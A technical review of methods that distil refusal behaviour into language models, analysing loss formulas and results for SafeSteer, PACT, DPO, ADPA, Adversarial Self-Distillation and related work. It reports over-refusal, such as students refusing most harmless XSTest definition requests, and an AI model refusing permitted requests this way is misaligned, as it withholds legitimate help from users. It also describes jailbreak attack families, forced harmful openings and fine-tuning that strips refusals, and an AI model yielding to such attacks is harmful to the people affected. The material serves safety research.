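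Consider one token in W with teacher probability T. Its term, S · log(S/T), has the derivative log(S/T) + 1 with respect to S. This is zero at

S = T/e ≈ 0.37 · T.

If tokens outside W can absorb the remaining probability, the loss is lowest when the student gives each selected token about 37% of the probability the teacher does. This is because each derivative contains an extra 1, which shifts the minimum when the loss covers only a subset of the vocabulary. In ordinary reverse KL, the extra 1 has no effect because the probabilities over the whole vocabulary must add up to one.

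In the usual example, the teacher opens with a refusal with probability 0.95. If W contains all the refusal openings, a student that matches the teacher has a loss of 0, while one that refuses with probability 0.35 has a loss of −0.35, the minimum. The table compares the gradients on the refusal logit, again treating refusal openings as a single token. Negative gradients make refusals more likely.

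| Student's refusal probability | Full reverse KL | Sum over W only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.075 | −0.035 |
| 0.1 | −0.46 | −0.11 |
| 0.35 | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.74 | +0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.07 | +0.09 |

According to the formula, training encourages refusals while they are rare and discourages them once they pass 35%. This conclusion comes from the printed loss, not from measurements of the trained students, which did become safer on average. Twenty-five small updates may leave the student well short of the loss's minimum. Where the student has begun to comply, refusal words start out very unlikely, so the loss raises their probability as intended. At the first token, probability that leaves W may go to refusal openings outside W.

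The researchers say they deliberately left the probabilities unnormalised, and they tested the alternative. Rescaling both models' probabilities to sum to one over W reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average ASR further, to 0.21%, but also lowered its general ability by three points. For Llama-3.2-3B, rescaling cut GSM8K accuracy from 72.0% to 48.7% without improving safety. According to the researchers, the unnormalised sum limits the total probability the student gives to W, whereas the rescaled loss allows training to inflate it.

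There may be a simpler reason. If s and t are the student's and teacher's total probabilities on W, the unnormalised sum equals

ℓ = s · [ KL over W after rescaling + log( s/t ) ].

The factor s makes the loss tiny wherever the student gives W little probability, as it does in the middle of most sentences. Rescaling removes this factor, so the loss has full strength even at positions where none of the 50 words belongs, which would make training both more forceful and more damaging.

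Adding ROPD's pooled bucket for all other tokens would move the loss's minimum back to the teacher's probabilities without constraining the relative proportions of those other tokens. Subtracting S(v) and adding T(v) to each term would also restore the minimum, because the derivative would then be log(S/T), which is zero when S = T. The published comparisons don't include either change.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison with forward KL, which reduced scores in mathematics and programming. If the forward version also summed over W without rescaling, its terms, T · log(T/S), would keep falling as S rose, and the loss would be lowest when the student put all its probability on the 50 tokens, even at positions where the teacher gave them very little. The result is therefore weak evidence about which direction of KL is better when the divergence is properly defined.

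### Safety, ability and over-refusal

The researchers measured ASR on seven collections of harmful requests and general ability on five benchmarks. DPO-Mix trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, half of them chosen for helpfulness and half for safety. BFPO is another preference method. Each cell gives the average ASR, then the average ability score, both measured with the model always picking its most probable token.

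| Student | Starting model | DPO-Mix | BFPO | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% / 71.68 | 1.70% / 67.10 | 1.14% / 71.49 | 0.91% / 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% / 68.90 | 8.89% / 61.44 | 3.75% / 69.48 | 1.48% / 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% / 63.61 | 4.42% / 61.62 | 5.34% / 63.07 | 4.06% / 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% / 63.64 | 15.76% / 61.20 | 2.49% / 63.02 | 3.54% / 63.18 |

SafeSteer worked best on the Qwen models. (The 1.48% average should be 1.60%, based on the seven scores behind it, but the ranking stays the same.) On Llama-3-8B it barely improved on the starting model, and BFPO did clearly better. The researchers used a learning rate ten times lower for the Llama models, which may be why they changed so little. All the starting models were already quite safe, so these results show how well the method improves existing refusals, but not whether it can teach a model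 to refuse in the first place.

DPO-Mix was a weak baseline. It made two of the four students less safe, and it lowered the students' average ability mainly because their scores on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, fell by 13 to 37 points. BFPO is a fairer comparison, and it preserved ability about as well as SafeSteer did. SafeSteer's clearer advantage over BFPO is that it needed less data. It used 100 harmful prompts, plus 320 instructions to build the teacher and choose the tokens, whereas BFPO trained on all of PKU-SafeRLHF.

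The small loss of ability also depends on how tokens are chosen from the model's output. When the researchers sampled from the models' full distributions, Llama-3.2-3B's average ability score fell from 60.1 to 55.6 after training, and its score on a set of harder mathematics problems fell from 35.4% to 23.8%.

The students did not copy the steered teacher's refusals of harmless instructions, such as its reply that cleaning a showerhead was "not recommended or safe". Llama-3-8B refused 1.6% of the 805 test instructions before training and 1.2% after. The Qwen students' refusal rates rose slightly, from 2.2% to 4.0% and from 1.4% to 2.7%, or about 14 and 11 extra refusals. Some of these may not be real refusals, because the test counts any reply containing a word such as "illegal" as a refusal.

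It is unclear whether restricting the loss to 50 tokens prevented over-refusal. The loss never compared the student and teacher on harmless prompts, and training was very short, so a loss over the whole vocabulary might also not have made the student refuse ordinary requests. The paper gives no refusal rates for a whole-vocabulary version. The 805 instructions are also mostly harmless, so testing on them would not show whether the student became too cautious about requests that only sound dangerous.

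SafeSteer depends on a refusal direction that already exists in the model, so the researchers do not expect it to work on purely pretrained checkpoints.

### Choosing positions instead of words

*EOPSA* also trains on a small part of the signal, but it selects positions in the reply and compares the teacher and student over the whole vocabulary at each one. Its students were post-trained models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. As in OPSA, the teacher is a copy of the student with a hidden instruction to refuse.

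The researchers found that about 8% of positions accounted for 80% of the KL between student and teacher. At these positions, they compared each model's most probable token and sorted the pairs into six categories, three of which concern safety.

- Pivot covers turns away from compliance, as when the student would write "The" and the teacher "Wait".
- Intent covers moves towards checking the request, such as "make" becoming "check".
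- Risk covers words such as "illegal" and "refuse".

The other categories are function words and punctuation, positions where both models favour the same token but with different confidence, and task-specific changes of wording. Together, these categories made up 71% of the high-KL positions and about half of the KL at those positions.

EOPSA computes a forward KL only at pivot, intent and risk positions, which it finds with word lists that a language model prepares before training. The KL at each position covers the full vocabulary, so unlike SafeSteer's sum, it is lowest when the student matches the teacher. EOPSA also caps the student's replies at 128 tokens until the teacher can turn at least 75% of longer unsafe beginnings into safe replies.

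For Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA trained on an average of 7.4 tokens per reply, compared with 797 for OPSA. It had a lower average ASR than OPSA (8.9% vs. 11.3%), refused fewer harmless requests (6.2% vs. 10.6%), and scored 1.8 points higher on reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, EOPSA was also safer than OPSA, but it refused 14.6% of harmless requests, up from 1.4% in the starting model, so choosing safety-related positions does not in itself prevent over-refusal.

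Before training, Qwen3-1.7B had an ASR of 45.6%. When it was trained on one category at a time, intent positions alone lowered ASR to 10.7%, although there was less than one such token for every two replies. The supposedly neutral categories also lowered ASR, with function words alone bringing it to 24.4%. Either the categories miss some of the words that steer a reply towards refusal, or training at almost any position in these replies moves the student towards the teacher's general behaviour.

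### Safety tokens in later fine-tuning

A short list of tokens can also help preserve refusals when a developer trains a finished model on a new task. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version as the latter answers harmful prompts. They choose the 50 tokens whose probability rises most, on average, from the base model to the tuned one. The list includes "I" and "cannot", but also "or" and the comma. Their method, PACT, adds a term to the fine-tuning loss, which is the forward KL over these tokens between a frozen copy of the starting model and the model in training.

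In their main test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 mathematics problems and 500 harmful examples. Its ASR on HarmBench rose from 7.0% to 94.5% under the ordinary loss and to 29.5% with PACT, with almost the same accuracy in mathematics. Qi and colleagues' constraint on early positions, which had held up against 100 harmful examples, did much worse here, with an ASR of 80.0%.

The choice of tokens contributed less to the success of PACT (Preserving Safety Alignment via Constrained Tokens) than its name suggests. In a test on news classification, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary gave a HarmBench ASR of 73.0%, and limiting it to the 50 tokens lowered the ASR only to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most safety-related tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from mixing in predictions that the frozen model made without seeing the prompt. A harmful prompt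 followed by the start of a harmful answer makes even the frozen model less likely to refuse, so the predictions it makes with the prompt are poor targets on the examples where the penalty matters.

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use an even shorter list of tokens: "I", "cannot" and "can't". They penalise the squared difference between each listed token's logit in the fine-tuned model and in the original. This is not a KL penalty, and it does not fix the token's probability. If the logit of "I" stays at 10 while the logit of "Sure" rises from 5 to 12, the probability of "I" falls from 0.99 to 0.12 (counting only those two tokens), but the penalty is zero.

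Even so, after training on ordinary Alpaca instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 31.7% of test prompts without the penalty and to none when the penalty covered only "I". Applying the penalty to randomly chosen tokens also made the fine-tuned model safer, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from keeping the model near its starting point in general. Wang and colleagues' experiments instead suggest that the choice of tokens matters. When they raised the logits of their 50 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B during generation, ASR fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising random tokens had almost no effect. But forcing words such as "or" and "cannot" into every sentence could also make harmful answers unreadable, and a low ASR would not distinguish unreadable answers from refusals.

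## Preference objectives with a teacher: DPO and advantage-guided distillation

The methods so far train a student to match a model that already gives suitable probabilities. A preference objective needs only pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and trains the model to favour that reply over the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used example, includes a frozen reference model, but this preserves ordinary behaviour much less effectively than a KL anchor. Three methods from 2025 add a teacher to preference training, although none has been tried on refusals.

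### From reward maximisation to DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Anthropic used after context distillation, the model S learns to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( S(·|x) || R(·|x) ).

Here x is a prompt, y is a whole reply written by S, and r is a reward that scores the reply. R is again a frozen copy of the starting model, and β > 0 sets the cost of moving away from it. For a fixed reward, the best possible model is

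S*(y|x) = R(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(S || S*), which is highest when S equals S*.

Suppose R refuses a harmful request 5% of the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The best model then refuses 28% of the time if β is 0.5, and 99.9% of the time if β is 0.1.

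DPO uses the formula in reverse, to express the reward in terms of the model: r = β log(S*/R) + β log Z. It also assumes that a person prefers reply y⁺ to reply y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z cancels, and the model can train on the preference labels without a separate reward model:

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log( S(y⁺|x)/R(y⁺|x) ) − log( S(y⁻|x)/R(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

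In the safety version that *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) sets out, y⁺ is a refusal and y⁻ is a harmful reply.

### How the loss can fall while refusals become rarer

Before training, S equals R, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 3 nats and that of the harmful reply by 23, the bracket is −3 + 23 = 20. The loss falls to −log σ(2) = 0.127, even though the refusal is now about 20 times less likely. The loss would be the same if the refusal had risen by 3 nats and the harmful reply had fallen by 17.

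If the two replies each began with a probability of 0.40, their combined probability has fallen from 0.80 to 0.02, and the total for all other replies has risen from 0.20 to 0.98. These other replies could be refusals in different words, new harmful answers or nonsense, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

For the same reason, DPO does not limit perplexity. The KL penalty in the original objective covers everything the model might write in reply to the training prompts, but DPO compares S with R only on two stored replies per prompt. If the log-probability of a 20-token refusal falls by 3 nats, its perplexity rises by 16%. The loss sets no limit on perplexity for ordinary text. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out that DPO has no explicit regulariser and cites a proof that it can converge to a degenerate distribution. If the refusal is preferred in every comparison, the loss keeps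 falling as the gap between the replies grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred reply's probability. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

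In their explanation, a token's logit is the inner product of the token's vector with the model's vector for the context, and DPO moves the context vector along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. For example, the tokens' vectors might differ in only one coordinate, with values of 2 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference between the preferred "No" and the rejected "Never" is then +1, and a step of that size changes the three logits by +2, −1 and −2. This lowers the loss by raising "No" relative to "Never", but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

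The same thing can happen with refusals. Razin and colleagues tried to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already safety-tuned, to refuse unsafe prompts through preference training, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### Likelihood terms, KL anchors and ordinary data

One remedy adds a likelihood term, −μ · log S(y⁺|x), to the loss. With μ = 0.1, a 3-nat fall in the refusal's log-probability adds 0.3 to the loss and a 3-nat rise subtracts 0.3, so the model whose refusal became more likely now has the lower loss. A safety margin, which *BSO* (2026) describes in a variant of DPO, changes the size of the gap the loss requires but does not determine either reply's probability.

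Razin and colleagues found that filtering the preference pairs worked better than adding a likelihood term. They sum the model's internal vectors over each reply to get H⁺ for the preferred reply and H⁻ for the rejected one, then compute H⁺ · H⁻ − ||H⁺||². A high score means that the model represents the two replies similarly and that training on the pair is likely to lower the preferred reply's probability. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals. Because the vectors are summed over tokens, a short refusal paired with a long harmful answer could still score highly, so choosing replies with opposite meanings may not be enough to keep the score low.

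*Beyond RLHF* proposes an explicit KL anchor:

L = −log σ( γ log( S(y⁺|x)/S(y⁻|x) ) ) + β · KL( S(·|x) || R(·|x) ),

where γ scales the preference. Its experiments cover summarisation and general chat. For refusals, the KL term should use only ordinary prompts, as in the general two-term loss.

Developers can also include harmless prompts in the DPO data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) does this, with a helpful answer preferred to an over-refusal. The pairs came from a fine-tuned version of Apertus-8B-Instruct, which never complied with most of the harmful prompts, so those prompts produced no pairs.

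Preference data without safety pairs can instead reduce refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave several versions of the base model OLMo-2-1B the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and then ran DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the version whose pretraining had ended with web text, and by 24.0 points in the version whose pretraining had ended with safety text. The web-text version also lost refusals during reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, despite a KL penalty towards the instruction-tuned model, so such a penalty evidently needs to cover the behaviour it is meant to protect.

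### Evidence on ability and perplexity

Measuring perplexity or KL on ordinary text before and after DPO would show directly how much the model had changed. The refusal experiments below use benchmark scores instead, which can stay level while perplexity rises.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard safety DPO with a staged version on LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Judging by their names, Qwen3-8B was already post-trained and the other two were base models. After standard DPO, the models scored 59.9%, 71.0% and 62.9% on MMLU. The staged version scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower but was considerably safer. Since both versions use DPO, this comparison does not show how much DPO itself reduced the models' ability.

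Over-refusal on XSTest was at most 1.6% for all three models under either version. *CompassDPO* (2026) tests variants of safety DPO on Llama-3.2-3B (a base model, judging by its name) and found high over-refusal for every method on difficult harmless requests from OR-Bench. The models and training data differ, but the contrast suggests that a near-zero XSTest score does not rule out over-refusal.

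A model can also reach good training metrics and still fail completely to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to teach refusals to small Brazilian-Portuguese models with DPO. In one attempt, an instruction-tuned model reached near-perfect training metrics but refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts. One would expect this if DPO made the harmful replies in the training data less likely but left other compliant replies more likely than a refusal.

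General preference training with DPO has had inconsistent effects on general ability. In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3.2-1B with the DPO-MIX-7K dataset, and the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of general benchmarks, rose from 42.00 to 42.70. In *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset and a model of the same size, and the score fell from 40.18 to 35.48. When they trained on HelpSteer2 instead, the score barely changed. DPO can therefore damage general ability, as it did for the DPO-Mix baseline in the SafeSteer comparison, but the damage depends heavily on the training data and settings.

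### Advantage-guided distillation

Gao and colleagues found that DPO helped large models more than small ones. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10 by GPT-4, it raised Mistral-7B's score by 0.34 points but lowered that of the 500-million-parameter Danube3 by 0.02. Their method, Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment (ADPA), applies DPO to a large teacher and passes on what the teacher learned. Training has five stages.

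1. The researchers fine-tune a teacher and a student on 10,000 instructions with answers. Both are base models beforehand, judging by their names. This produces the reference teacher, T_ref, and the student's starting model for distillation.
2. They train a copy of the reference teacher with DPO, producing the DPO teacher, T_dpo.
3. The student writes a reply to each prompt in the preference data.
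4. Both teachers score these replies, and the researchers store the difference between their log-probabilities for the 50 most probable tokens at each position.
5. The student trains on the stored differences and on the preferred answers in the dataset.

The loss for one prompt is

L = L_next − γ Σ_t Σ_v S(v|c_t) · log( T_dpo(v|c_t) / T_ref(v|c_t) ),

where L_next is the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred answer, c_t is the context at position t of the student's reply, v is a token and γ is a weight. Multiplied by the β from the teacher's DPO training, the log-ratio is called the advantage. It estimates how much better a token is than the average choice at that point. A pair label gives one comparison between two whole replies, whereas the advantage gives a value for many possible tokens at every position.

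With full distributions, the inner sum equals

KL(S || T_ref) − KL(S || T_dpo).

Minimising the loss therefore moves the student towards the DPO teacher and away from the reference teacher. This is almost the opposite of a KL anchor, and only L_next limits this movement.

Suppose the reference teacher opens with a refusal 30% of the time and the DPO teacher does so 95% of the time. The log-ratio is ln(0.95/0.30) = 1.15 for refusing and ln(0.05/0.70) = −2.64 for anything else. If the student refuses 1% of the time and γ = 1, the gradient on the refusal logit is −0.01 · 0.99 · 3.79 = −0.038. This is about half as strong as the −0.075 for reverse KL, so ADPA would also start slowly on a student that rarely refuses. If the student refuses 50% of the time, the gradient is −0.95, which is stronger than reverse KL's −0.74.

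Unlike reverse KL, this term keeps pushing the student after it matches the teacher's probabilities. On its own, it is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the token with the highest ratio, even if both teachers give that token a low probability. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a log-ratio of 4.6, well above the refusal's 1.15. Keeping only the DPO teacher's top 50 tokens removes many such cases, but it also discards tokens that were in the reference teacher's top 50 and dropped out after DPO. If "Sure" were one of them, the student would not receive the large negative value that should discourage that token.

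### ADPA's results

The table gives results for LLaMA-3.2-1B, with LLaMA-3.1-8B as the teacher and DPO-MIX-7K as the training data. Ordinary distillation uses forward KL on preferred answers. Dual-Constrained Knowledge Distillation (DCKD) uses forward KL to the DPO teacher on both preferred and rejected answers. ADPA+ runs DCKD, then ADPA. The win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins against the ADPA student.

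| Model or training | MT-Bench | Win rate | Leaderboard average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.29 | 25.1% | 42.00 | 6.82% |
| DPO | 3.40 | 33.2% | 42.70 | 6.59% |
| Ordinary distillation | 3.40 | 34.1% | 42.53 | 7.05% |
| DCKD | 3.50 | 37.5% | 42.69 | 7.51% |
| ADPA | 3.88 | 50.0% | 43.38 | 5.31% |
| ADPA+ | 4.02 | 53.8% | 43.03 | 5.16% |
| DPO teacher | 6.26 | 81.7% | 64.24 | 48.01% |

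ADPA+ gave the best conversational answers but made the student slightly worse at mathematics. Reply quality rose as γ increased to 3 and fell at higher values, as one might expect when the term that γ weights has no natural stopping point.

When Gao and colleagues removed the reference teacher, the win rate against full ADPA fell to between 31.6% and 46.2% across three students. This shows that the log-ratio is better than the DPO teacher's log-probabilities alone, but not that it is better than reverse KL, because the term without the reference teacher is −Σ S(v) log T_dpo(v), which equals the reverse KL plus the student's entropy. Minimising this sum also makes the student's output less varied.

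The source of the text mattered too. With Danube2-1.8B as the student, training on preferred or teacher-written replies won only about 30% of comparisons against training on the student's own replies. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the student training on the kind of text it generates in use. But training on the dataset's rejected replies, which the student had not written, did almost as well as training on the student's own, winning 49.1% of comparisons. This fits Shang and colleagues' argument for letting a teacher correct replies that the teacher would be unlikely to write.

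### Rankings and values as teacher signals

Preference-Aligned Distillation (PAD) and Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD) take different information from the teacher.

| Method | What the teacher supplies | Replies used in training |
|---|---|---|
| ADPA | A log-ratio for each likely token | Written by the student |
| PAD | A probability for each possible ranking of several replies | Written by the student |
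| TVKD | A value for each whole reply, computed from its logits | Stored preference pairs |

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, introduced PAD to train the student on how strongly the teacher prefers one reply to another. The student writes four replies to each prompt. The student's score for each reply is its average log-probability per token. The teacher's score is a weighted sum of the same average under the teacher (weight 0.2) and the log-probability that the teacher picks the reply when given all four as a multiple-choice question (weight 0.8). PAD converts each model's scores into a probability distribution over all possible rankings of the replies, then minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions.

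The students were already instruction-tuned. With Gemma-2-9B-it as the teacher, PAD raised Gemma-2-2B-it's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for reply length, from 39.5% to 49.6%, while DPO reached 43.8%. Most of PAD's gain came from the multiple-choice question, without which it reached only 41.6%. The teacher's log-probabilities for the replies were therefore a much weaker guide than its answers to that question.

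PAD also preserves less nuance than its description of the problem suggests, because it multiplies the scores by 10 before converting them to probabilities. If the teacher picks one of two equally likely replies 60% of the time, the scaled gap is 10 · 0.8 · ln(0.6/0.4) = 3.24, which gives that reply a 96% target probability of being preferred. Like DPO, PAD compares replies only with one another, so lowering the average log-probability of all four replies by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not keep perplexity from rising. A student that refuses 5% of the time would include a refusal in only 19% of its sets of four, so most sets would contain no safe reply for PAD to rank.

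TVKD keeps the DPO pairs and adds the teacher's value function, V(c) = β log Σ exp( Q(v|c)/β ), where Q is the DPO-trained teacher's logit for token v. The value is high when the teacher sees many promising ways to continue. Kwon and colleagues add the change in value at each token to the reward. Over a whole reply, the intermediate values cancel, as does the value of the prompt that both replies share. The loss is then

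L = −log σ( β log S(y⁺|x) − β log S(y⁻|x) − α [ V(end of y⁺) − V(end of y⁻) ] ),

where α sets the teacher's influence. If the first two terms give 2 and the teacher's term is 1, the loss is 0.313 instead of 0.127, and the student keeps widening the gap for longer. In theory, this changes how the student learns without changing which policy is best. The formula requires raw logits, because with β = 1, log-probabilities would give a value of zero in every context. It has no reference model, so it offers no more protection for perplexity than DPO.

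In Kwon and colleagues' tests on DPO-MIX, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 3.97 on MT-Bench with TVKD, 3.73 with ADPA and 3.70 with DPO. ADPA's lead over DPO was much smaller than in the original paper, and on HelpSteer2 it did worse than DPO. The two teams used different judges, which may explain some of the discrepancy. One result also weakens TVKD's explanation: the value-based score identified the preferred reply only 25.8% of the time, which is better than the 19.6% for log-probabilities but well below the 50% expected from guessing between two replies.

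### Safety evaluation

The ADPA, PAD and TVKD papers test general preferences, using benchmarks for conversation, instruction following, knowledge and reasoning. None reports an attack success rate, a refusal rate on harmful prompts or over-refusal. Gu and colleagues use a harmful reply to illustrate why the strength of a preference matters, but they do not measure whether PAD makes such replies rarer.

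ADPA looks the easiest to adapt, because a teacher trained with DPO on refusals could be compared with the same model before that training to isolate what safety training changed. Bach and colleagues similarly use the difference between an aligned model and a base model in their hybrid teacher. A fair test would give ADPA and forward KL the same safety teacher and the same student-written replies, then measure refusals, over-refusal and KL on ordinary prompts.

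## Refusing reworded and borderline requests

A student may refuse an unseen harmful prompt because it has learned what makes a request harmful, or only because the prompt resembles ones in its training data. The difference matters when someone rewords a harmful request or asks a harmless question that sounds dangerous. Three studies from 2026 address such cases with self-teaching, as ThinkSafe and OPSA do, and all three used only post-trained models as students.

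### Four tests of generalisation

If the training data teach a student model to refuse requests for help with burglary, for example, researchers can test in four ways how far those refusals extend.

- New prompts of the same kind are other requests about burglary.
- New subjects are harmful requests about something else, such as credit card fraud.
- Disguised requests ask for help with burglary inside a story, in altered spelling or with extra text that confuses the model.
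- Harmless lookalikes include a question from someone locked out of their own house.

Success on one test does not guarantee success on the others, as three imaginary students show.

| Student | New prompts | New subjects | Disguised requests | Harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses any mention of breaking in | Passes | Fails | Fails if the disguise avoids the words | Fails |
| Refuses all plainly worded harmful requests | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
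| Refuses everything | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A student that refuses harmful requests framed as fiction may still fail to refuse them when their spelling is altered, or when they use a prompt template or language absent from training.

### Adversarial Self-Distillation

A safety-tuned model often refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version of it. In Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), which trains in rounds, Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore give the teacher the plain request and the student the disguised one.

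1. Attack programs search for disguised versions of 100 harmful requests that get past the current student. They use five families of attack, including added text, random changes to the wording and rewriting by another model.
2. The researchers keep the successful attacks. They drop any request that the teacher answers harmfully even in its plain form.
3. The student replies to the disguised requests. A judge model picks out the harmful replies, and the teacher scores every token in them.
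4. The updated student becomes both the student and the teacher for the next round.

With x for the plain request, x̃ for the disguised one and y for a reply of n tokens, the refusal term is

L_h = mean over harmful replies of (1/n) Σ w_t · KL( S(·|x̃, y so far) || T(·|x, y so far) ).

The reverse KL covers the teacher's 100 most probable tokens and one bucket for the rest. The weight w_t stays between 0.8 and 1.2 and adjusts for changes in the student since it generated the reply. The benign anchor, a KL term on ordinary prompts, has the same weight as L_h in the total loss. Replies that the judge labels safe add nothing to L_h, so this refusal term is zero when every attack in a batch fails.

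Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the student's refusals can differ from the teacher's. Let r_S and r_T be the probabilities that the student and teacher eventually refuse after a given opening, and let K be the total KL over the rest of the reply. Then

|r_S − r_T| ≤ √(K/2).

K is the KL divergence between teacher and student, summed over the tokens of a response. If the teacher returns to a refusal 95% of the time and K is 0.02 nats, the student must do so at least 85% of the time. But an average of 0.01 nats per token over 200 tokens gives K = 2, and the bound then lets the two rates differ by up to 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. The training loss averages over tokens instead of summing, so it can be small even when the bound is useless.

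### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The researchers tested ASD on 100 JailbreakBench requests that were not in the training data. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of more than 3,000 attempts worked, so their attack success rate (ASR) is a much stricter measure than one based on a single reply. The table compares ASD with distributional adversarial training (DAT), an earlier defence that trains on a fixed refusal and lowers the probability of stored harmful replies.

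| Student and training | ASR, all attacks | ASR, plain request repeated | MMLU | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, none | 100% | 29% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, DAT | 44% | 1% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, ASD | 14% | 1% | 78.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, none | 100% | 37% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DAT | 47% | 0% | 63.1% | 42.4% |
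| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ASD | 8% | 5% | 63.3% | 44.0% |

ASD made both students much harder to jailbreak and barely changed their MMLU scores. The Llama result probably somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers reported the round with the lowest ASR on the test requests. Three rounds later, ASR had risen from 8% to 16%.

All the disguises in the test came from attack families that the researchers had also used in training. The Qwen student had not trained on repeated plain requests, but its ASR on them fell from 29% to 1%. The Llama student had trained on such requests, yet they were its most common remaining weakness.

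Forced harmful openings were new to both students. After eight forced tokens, the DAT version of Qwen no longer refused directly and often produced broken text, while the ASD version still refused in a substantial share of cases. ASD had no such advantage on Llama, where both versions gave harmful continuations 9% of the time, and DAT refused explicitly in 16% of cases compared with 6% for ASD. The evidence that ASD teaches a student to recover from unfamiliar compliant openings therefore comes only from Qwen.

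Implementations of the same attack can also differ greatly in strength. The original DAT paper reported an ASR of 0% for its Qwen model against the rewriting attack PAIR, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues' implementation of PAIR succeeded on 35% of requests to the same model.

### Over-refusal and the benign anchor

ASD led the Qwen student to refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a problem that MMLU does not measure. The student refused 92% of XSTest's requests for definitions and 80% of those that apply a violent verb to a harmless target. One response described terminating a Python process as inappropriate, then gave the commands for it.

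The result is far worse without the anchor. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one round with and without it, and did the same with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals the teacher wrote.

| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ASR, all attacks | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ASD with anchor, one round | 98% | 75.6% |
| ASD without anchor, one round | 1% | 0.0% |
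| SFT with anchor, one round | 51% | 40.4% |
| SFT without anchor, one round | 4% | 1.2% |
| SFT with anchor, three rounds | 2% | 3.6% |

The student trained by ASD without an anchor resembles the hypothetical student that refuses everything. With the anchor, one round of ASD barely improved safety, so the low ASR in the main results took several rounds, during which over-refusal increased.

ASD's final Llama student has an ASR of 8% and answers 44.0% of harmless requests, so it looks far more useful than the SFT student after three rounds. But its training also included an instruction telling the teacher to refuse, and half of its anchor prompts were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The SFT runs had neither, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from matching probabilities.

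### On-Policy Consistency Training

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, apply the same idea to sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) as well as to jailbreaks. The frozen teacher reads a clean prompt and the student reads one with misleading content added. The student writes the reply, and for each token y_t the training signal is

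δ_t = log S(y_t|x̃, y so far) − log T(y_t|x, y so far).

This uses only the token the student wrote, whereas ASD compares probabilities for 100 tokens and a bucket. In the usual example, where the student refuses with probability 0.01 and the teacher with probability 0.95, δ is −4.55 if the student opens with a refusal and 2.99 if it opens with something else. The average of δ is the reverse KL, 2.91 nats, but only one reply in a hundred contains a refusal to learn from. The scarcity of refusals could have slowed the jailbreak training, because Han and colleagues chose disguises that had already worked against the students for more than 90% of the training requests. They sampled eight replies to each prompt from the Qwen students, which gave a rare refusal more chances to appear.

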